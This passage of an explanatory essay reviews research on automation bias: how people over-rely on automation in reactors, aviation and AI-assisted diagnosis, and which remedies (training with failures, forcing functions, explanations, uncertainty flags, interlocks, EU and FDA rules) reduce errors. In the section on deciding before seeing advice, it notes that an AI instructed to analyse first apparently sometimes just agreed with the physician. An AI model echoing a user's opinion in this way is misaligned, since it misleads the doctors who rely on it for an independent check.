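Harm was most likely when the machine went from analysing information (the second of the four stages) to choosing an action (the third). The correlations measure how regularly an outcome changed, not by how much. Only nine of the experiments measured performance on the main task after the automation broke down, and five of those found a decline.

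Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance on the main task after a breakdown and found no effect. Another does support the trade-off. Airline pilots who used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft did better than unaided pilots when its advice was right and worse when it was wrong. The meta-analysis left this result out of its figure for breakdowns, which covered only cases where people had to take over the task.

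### Reactor operators in a simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning's own field gave them reason to doubt the trade-off. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four studies in nuclear simulators. In one, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers found 17 probable cases of operators losing track of the plant, but not the drop in performance they had expected. In another, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting how people handled failures. However, most participants in that study were engineers, and they worked alone.

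*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the best-known experiment. Licensed crews in a full simulator followed procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computer. While they tested the system that relieves pressure in the reactor, a valve stuck open, much as at Three Mile Island. The computer could not continue, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the leak. A higher degree of automation had no significant effect on how quickly or how well crews handled the fault, and their awareness of the situation improved.

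Three of the four meta-analysts replied, with one new colleague. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is the degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that the computer had kept working when a valve failed, and that a working computer might well help people manage a broken valve. A proper test would have the computer recommend a wrong step, fail to report something important or become unavailable.

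They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the two sides of the trade-off, and eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. The operators reported more difficulty staying involved as the degree of automation rose, which the lumberjack effect predicts.

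Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objection that they had too little data by adding data from two more scenarios. They calculated that this gave them a 94% chance of detecting a real effect on the crews' performance, but they still found none. They also rejected a narrow definition of automation failure, because automation can mislead people when a sensor or another part of the plant breaks. The crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 supports their view, because the plane's autothrottle worked as designed but received a false height from a faulty altimeter.

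Their experiment left out the most dangerous part of that accident, which was that the autothrottle carried on with the wrong action. The simulator's computer instead stopped and left the crew with a visible problem. The crews also met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so after the first they had less reason to be surprised. The 2020 experiment is good evidence that automating a procedure need not make experts worse at handling a fault in the plant, but it is weak evidence about automation that gives experts wrong advice.

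The meta-analysis has the opposite weakness. It supports the trade-off in short tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but it does not show how large the effect is among professionals. Wickens and colleagues accepted that this was still an open question and wanted more experiments as realistic as Jamieson and Skraaning's.

Even if more automation leads operators to make more errors when it fails, less automation is not necessarily safer. Suppose a higher degree of automation cuts operators' error rate from 2% to 1% while it works, but raises it from 10% to 40% when it fails. If all errors were equally serious, the higher degree would be safer as long as the automation failed in fewer than about 3% of cases. Most automation in aircraft and reactors fails much less often than that. But errors made during a failure may be much more harmful, which would lower the threshold.

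### When a person and an AI do better together

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was the stronger partner, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

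In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors who had access to it scored 76%. The trial's 50 doctors had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Answers earned points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis as well as for naming the right one. A language model writes such lists quickly and completely, so part of its lead may have come from the thoroughness of its written answers. The researchers had also refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the doctors wrote their own.

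A person and an automated system can do better together than either would alone only if each is right in some cases where the other is wrong, and the person can usually tell which one is right. Suppose that in 100 cases a doctor and an AI are both right in 65, only the doctor is right in 10, only the AI is right in 20, and both are wrong in 5. The doctor alone gets 75 right and the AI alone gets 85. If the doctor picks the right answer in 80% of the 30 cases where only one of them is right, the pair gets 65 + 24 = 89, more than either alone. At 60%, the pair gets 83, which is better than the doctor but worse than the AI.

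The table repeats this for a weaker and a stronger AI. In the first row, the doctor alone is right in 25 cases and the AI alone in 10. In the last row, the doctor alone is right in one case and the AI alone in 24.

| Doctor alone | AI alone | Pair, if the doctor settles 60% of disagreements correctly | Pair, at 80% | Share the doctor must settle correctly to beat both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 60 | 71 | 78 | over 71% |
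| 75 | 85 | 83 | 89 | over 67% |
| 75 | 98 | 89 | 94 | over 96% |

A doctor can improve on a very accurate AI only by judging almost every disagreement correctly. A doctor who overrules it on a hunch will usually make the result worse. Models in 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4 was, so more diagnostic work probably now resembles the last row. But written cases exaggerate the AI's advantage, because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record.

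Results from 2025 were better for doctors working with AI. Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases about managing patients, where several decisions may be reasonable, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it. The doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. In a study of nearly 40,000 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, an AI reviewed clinicians' decisions and raised concerns. Reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those who did not. The study did not test the AI alone, so it does not show whether clinicians using it did better than the AI would have by itself.

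In the 2026 trial of sepsis treatment, doctors given an AI's recommendation did better than unaided doctors and better than the AI's own advice, though chance could explain their lead over unaided doctors. If the gain is real, it came partly from doctors who changed the recommendation, so a doctor and an AI can sometimes reach an answer together that neither would have given alone.

A hospital can also combine doctors and AI without asking the doctor to judge the AI. In the ScreenTrustCAD screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the examination to a joint review even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than two radiologists alone. It also kept the radiologists' first readings independent of the AI, which they would not be if its advice appeared on the screen.

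### Rare disasters and frequent small gains

In 2025, the airline accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights, according to figures from the airlines' trade association reported in newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). Deaths rose from 244 to 394, mostly because of the Air India crash and the collision near Washington. A safety measure could prevent dozens of minor accidents in a year without visibly changing the death toll.

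Automation's frequent benefits are easier to measure than its rare failures. MASAI could detect an improvement because radiologists found hundreds of cancers in each group. Detecting a rare failure may take more experience than anyone can collect before the system goes into use. If a new aircraft design has no fatal accident in some number of flights, the highest accident rate still plausible is about three divided by that number. Showing that the design is at least as safe as the fourth generation, which has 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, would take about 75 million flights without a fatal accident. All fourth-generation aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025. Regulators therefore have to rely on analysis and on assumptions about people, such as Boeing's expectation that pilots would respond to MCAS within three seconds.

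A good safety record can also be misleading. Suppose an automated system saves ten lives a year but has a hidden fault that kills 300 people each time it causes a disaster. If that happens once in 50 years on average, the system saves 500 lives for every 300 people it kills. If it happens once in 25 years, the system saves only 250 and does more harm than good. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 82% in the first case and 66% in the second, so a disaster-free decade is only weak evidence of which case is true.

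The fault may also affect many places at once. A tired radiologist misses cancers in one clinic, but faulty screening software could miss the same kind of tumour in every clinic that uses it. The tumours might be found years later in different hospitals, where nobody would connect them.

Even with exact figures, people could reasonably disagree about which system is better. Someone who counts only lives would accept the system that fails once in 50 years. Someone else might object that it kills different people from the ones it saves, or that a reactor accident can also force people out of their towns and contaminate land for decades.

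## What reduces these errors?

People catch more of a machine's mistakes if they have already seen it fail, and one recent trial suggests that marking doubtful answers also helps. Making people think before they accept advice has had weaker results. Physical safeguards can protect people even when nobody notices the mistake, but the evidence for them comes from accidents, not experiments. From December 2027, European law will require makers and users of some AI systems to provide for human oversight, which people often do badly in experiments.

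### Training with a machine that fails

Telling people that a machine can be wrong does little by itself to reduce these errors. The students in the 1999 flight experiment knew their aid could be wrong, but most still followed its wrong prompts. Seeing the machine fail may work better because it lowers trust sharply and gives people a reason to check.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared warning people that an automatic aid might fail with also letting them see it fail. They had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check its diagnosis by clicking on gauges. The researchers warned all of them that the aid might fail, but only half saw it fail in training, when it missed two of ten faults.

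In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults before. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups overlooked it at similar rates (22% and 18%), presumably because all the students had now seen a miss.

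The training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. The same research group had earlier found that trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but did not look at the gauges more often while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of every function the machine performs.

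Seeing an aid give a wrong diagnosis does make people less likely to follow a later one. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 students used a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Those who had seen the early failure also checked slightly more of the relevant readings (97% against 92%) and did not take significantly longer to decide.

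A similar reduction among radiologists could leave far fewer tumours undetected. In the earlier example, where an AI missed 50 of 1,000 tumours, a radiologist who accepted 80% of its misses would leave 41 undetected, and one who accepted 18% would leave 13. Radiologists may not respond as the students did, but a hospital could find out by including past scans that its AI got wrong in their training.

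The main doubt is how long the effect lasts. The students met the second failure within two hours of the first, while a doctor may use a tool for months without noticing an error. The evidence from professionals is also less encouraging. Airline pilots who had practised with puzzling instruments did no better than others in the NASA simulator tests, and a 20-hour course did not protect the doctors in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. The student experiments are compatible with this conclusion if training makes the errors rarer without eliminating them.

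### Practice in flying by hand

Airlines can counter the loss of skill with practice. In its 2022 guidance on managing the flight path, the FAA encourages them to let pilots fly by hand for the whole departure and arrival at least periodically, and perhaps for an entire flight. The captain should decide each time, weighing the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. Airlines should also make sure that pilots on long flights with relief crews regularly get time at the controls.

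The guidance is not binding, and it advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless an airline has scientific evidence for them. That is sensible because the pilot studies do not show how much practice is enough. In the German simulator studies, pilots with more recent practice flew more precisely. This supports practice in general but does not show that airlines with such a policy have fewer accidents. Hand-flying also takes up attention, so practising in busy airspace could cause the errors it is meant to prevent.

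Simulator training avoids that risk, but pilots often know the exercises in advance. The FAA therefore recommends unexpected scenarios, such as a hand-flown visual approach from 20 miles out without guidance bars, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control. It also notes that accident reports link hand-flying errors during unusual events to weaknesses in thinking skills, such as judging the situation. That fits the NASA study, in which pilots controlled the aircraft better than they kept track of the flight. US airlines must now train pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed and to recover from a stall, the two problems the crew of Air France 447 faced.

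### Deciding before seeing the advice

A machine's advice can bias a person's judgement, so one remedy is to make people think about the problem before they see the advice. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

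In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people online looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

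| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | no advice | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance but did not improve overall performance. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Judging from the figures, people answered about 72% of the other questions correctly when they saw the advice at once, and about 67% with a forcing step. People given a forcing step rejected more bad advice, but they seem to have rejected more good advice too. They still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

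Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer might choose the one that misleads them most. The designs also seemed to help people who enjoy mental effort more than they helped people who enjoy it less. This difference appeared mainly in the full answer, which included the replacement, while both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient.

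A newer trial with doctors found no advantage in deciding first. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians up to six diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first, while others answered first and revised their answers after seeing it. Those who saw the AI first averaged 85% and those who decided first averaged 82%, a difference that chance could explain. The second group had averaged 75% before seeing the AI's analysis.

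The AI-first group scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. Physicians who decided first may have held on to their own ideas when the AI had better ones. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards.

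The trial was a good test of whether doctors use good advice but a poor test of whether they resist bad advice, because it planted no errors in the AI's answers and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group. Whether people form their own judgement before or after seeing the machine's answer matters most when their independent judgement is the main protection against the machine's mistakes. The ScreenTrustCAD breast-screening study made use of that independence.

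When the person decides first, their answer can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggest that it did not always do so. An AI that has read the physician's opinion may simply agree with it, so the software should finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

### Explanations

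People often take the presence of an explanation as a sign that a machine is competent, and do not check the explanation for the faulty step that would help them reject a mistake. In the meal experiment, people who received explained advice did far worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who received no advice.

The form of an AI's explanation may matter. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's answers in a different form: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

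| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI, in points | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues think it helped radiologists spot the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. They accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more often, and GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step.

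To separate the effect of the format from the model's accuracy, the researchers looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in those cases, but this analysis left out the cases where AI help could make the most difference. The reasoning still helped in another analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right.

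Radiologists who saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses followed the model's wrong first choice more than twice as often as those in the other groups. This finding matters because many tools produce such lists, which look like good medical practice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. A tool could instead show one diagnosis with the evidence against it, but researchers would have to test whether that works better.

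### Marking the answers to doubt

Since a busy doctor cannot check every answer, a signal that flags the doubtful ones could help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such a signal with 72 physicians trained in using AI (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026). Each physician diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors the researchers had planted. Half the physicians also saw two "nudges". One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, meant to set their expectations. The other was a score and a traffic-light colour for each case, based on the average rating from three LLMs from different families.

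The physicians with the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 15 points on those cases. In the group's earlier trial, errors in half the cases had lowered average scores by 11.6 points, so the nudges may have prevented much of that kind of loss. But the two trials used different models and doctors. It is also unclear which nudge worked, because the physicians saw both together.

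The traffic light is itself automation, and its value depends on how many errors it flags. Suppose an LLM gives a doctor 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. The light turns red on 10% of the correct answers. As in the earlier example of checking an LLM, a check takes ten minutes and always finds any error, while an uncaught error wastes 500 minutes. The table compares two lights.

| | Light turns red on 80% of errors | Light turns red on 40% of errors |
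|---|---|---|
| Answers marked red | 135 | 115 |
| Errors marked green | 10 | 30 |
| Minutes lost if she checks only red answers | 6,350 | 16,150 |
| Minutes lost if she checks every answer | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A staff member with the more accurate light saves time by checking only the red answers. With the less accurate one, she should ignore the colours and check every answer, but she can't tell which one she has. The errors the researchers planted may have been easier for other LLMs to catch than ChatGPT's own errors, because models trained on similar text can share the same mistakes. A hospital should therefore measure how often the light shows green for the tool's real errors before letting staff rely on the light.

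### Designing machines that people can check

Designers can prevent some errors that training leaves in place. For example, they can make displays show what the equipment is doing and not only what it was commanded to do. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required control rooms to show directly whether relief valves were open or closed. The evidence for this approach comes from accidents like that one, where a lamp showed only that a valve had been commanded to close and the crew believed it was closed.

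Pilots sometimes read mode labels without taking them in, so a display might do better to show the consequence of a mode. "Speed not protected" would have been more useful to the Asiana crew than "HOLD", although a designer would need to test that wording on pilots. An alarm system should also have an independent signal that it is working, which the Ohio grid operators lacked. Removing needless alarms helps too, but the evidence that this makes hospital patients safer is weak.

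Systems can compare sensors to avoid acting on a false reading, as the revised MCAS on the 737 MAX does. Suppose a sensor falsely reads high on one flight in 100,000. A system that relies on one sensor will act wrongly at that rate. A system that needs two sensors to agree will act wrongly on one flight in 10 billion if their faults are independent. But if one fault in 100 affects both sensors, the rate is about one flight in 10 million. That is 100 times lower than with a single sensor, but 1,000 times higher than if the faults were independent.

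Faults can affect several sensors at once, as ice probably did to the airspeed probes on Air France 447. When two sensors disagree, comparing them does not reveal which is right, so the automation often has to stop and hand the task to a person. Comparing sensors therefore removes one kind of error but makes it more important that crews can take over.

Physical interlocks do not depend on anyone noticing a fault. The best evidence for them is the Therac-20, which had the same error that killed patients on the Therac-25, but whose protective circuits made it only a nuisance. Although the two machines differed in other ways, the circuits directly prevented the harm. However, an interlock protects only against dangers its designers foresaw. The valves at Fukushima, for example, protected against a leak but not against a loss of cooling.

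Designers cannot foresee everything people will do, so they need to test a system with its users. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses NUREG-0711, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), to review how a company has designed a control room around its operators. The review starts with problems at earlier plants and the division of tasks between people and machines, then covers displays, procedures, training and the monitoring of operators' performance once the plant is running.

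Late in the process, crews run the finished design through realistic scenarios in a simulator, a step called "integrated system validation". The crews should resemble the plant's future operators, so the designers cannot be the test subjects. The scenarios include failed instruments and displays as well as faults in the plant. The company has to set standards for acceptable performance.

Tests like these find common errors much more reliably than rare ones. If 30% of crews would make a certain mistake, the chance that all eight crews in a test avoid it is about 6%. If only 5% would make it, that chance is 66%, so the company would probably not see it. There is also little direct evidence of how many accidents such reviews prevent. The best argument for them is that designers' assumptions about people have been wrong before, and testing those assumptions is much cheaper than an accident.

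### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, decide not to follow that output, and intervene or stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

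These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, including some in critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. The date for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. The duties were delayed, according to the amendment's recitals, because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up.

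The later dates also exempt more systems. High-risk AI already in use when the duties begin will generally fall under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although separate rules apply to systems intended for public authorities. A hospital tool that entered service in 2027 might therefore avoid these requirements for years. The amendment also weakened a general training duty. Organisations once had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they need only take measures to support that knowledge, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), although overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent.

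Whether the FDA regulates clinical software depends partly on human review. Under a 2016 US law, software that supports a clinician's decisions can fall outside the definition of a medical device if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images remains a device. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that gives a single recommendation, saying it did not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

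This test depends on whether a clinician can review the reasoning, but a clinician who can do so may still accept a wrong answer. In the trial of explanations, radiologists had GPT-4's reasoning in front of them and no time limit, yet they followed its wrong diagnoses 30% of the time. The FDA could ask makers to measure how often typical users catch errors, as well as to show users the reasoning.

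### Who gets the blame

Courts can influence how people use AI by deciding whom to blame when a patient is harmed. In a 2026 experiment, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had worked with AI. Nearly 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice.

Hospitals might respond by requiring a second reading. If the radiologist does the first reading before seeing the AI's result, the hospital also gets an opinion independent of the AI. But jurors in an experiment do not sit through a trial, so real jurors might decide differently, and a procedure that protects a radiologist in court may not protect patients. A hurried second reading would add to the workload and might find very little.

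Blame could also push clinicians to defer to AI, as the earlier experiment on chemotherapy doses suggested. Suppose a doctor is 60% sure that the AI is wrong and she is right. Suppose also that if the patient is harmed, a court will blame her 20% of the time for following the AI and 40% of the time for overruling it. Her risk of blame is 0.4 × 40%, or 16%, if she overrules the AI, and 0.6 × 20%, or 12%, if she follows it. Following the AI is therefore safer for the doctor, even though overruling it is better for the patient. She would have to be more than two-thirds sure that the AI was wrong before overruling it also lowered her own risk.

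Courts could reduce that pressure by judging whether the doctor's reasoning was sound at the time, whichever way she decided. Hospitals could help by recording why doctors accept or overrule the advice, though staff would need time to do this. Neither experiment measured what doctors do, so it is uncertain how strongly fear of blame affects their decisions.

### Whether a duty to oversee can work

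The experiments support a serious objection to legal duties of oversight, which make a person responsible for catching a machine's mistakes. Bainbridge thought this could be an impossible task, and knowing about automation bias does not remove it. A company could also point to its overseer as proof of safety and then blame that person for failures, so it would have less reason to fix the machine.

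Defenders of these duties can reply that the alternative may be worse. Airline crews handle nearly all equipment malfunctions without harm, and most of the students in the 2010 experiment rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis even if they had never seen it fail. Article 14 also requires makers to build systems that people can understand and stop. An overseer with the right information and the authority to intervene is much better placed than the nurse in San Francisco was.

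Both sides are partly right, because how many mistakes people catch depends on the system and the task. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Regulators could ask for a test of what share ordinary staff catch when they work with the system at their usual pace, on cases that include its known mistakes. If the staff caught only one error in five, the maker would have to improve the system or add a safeguard that does not depend on the overseer.
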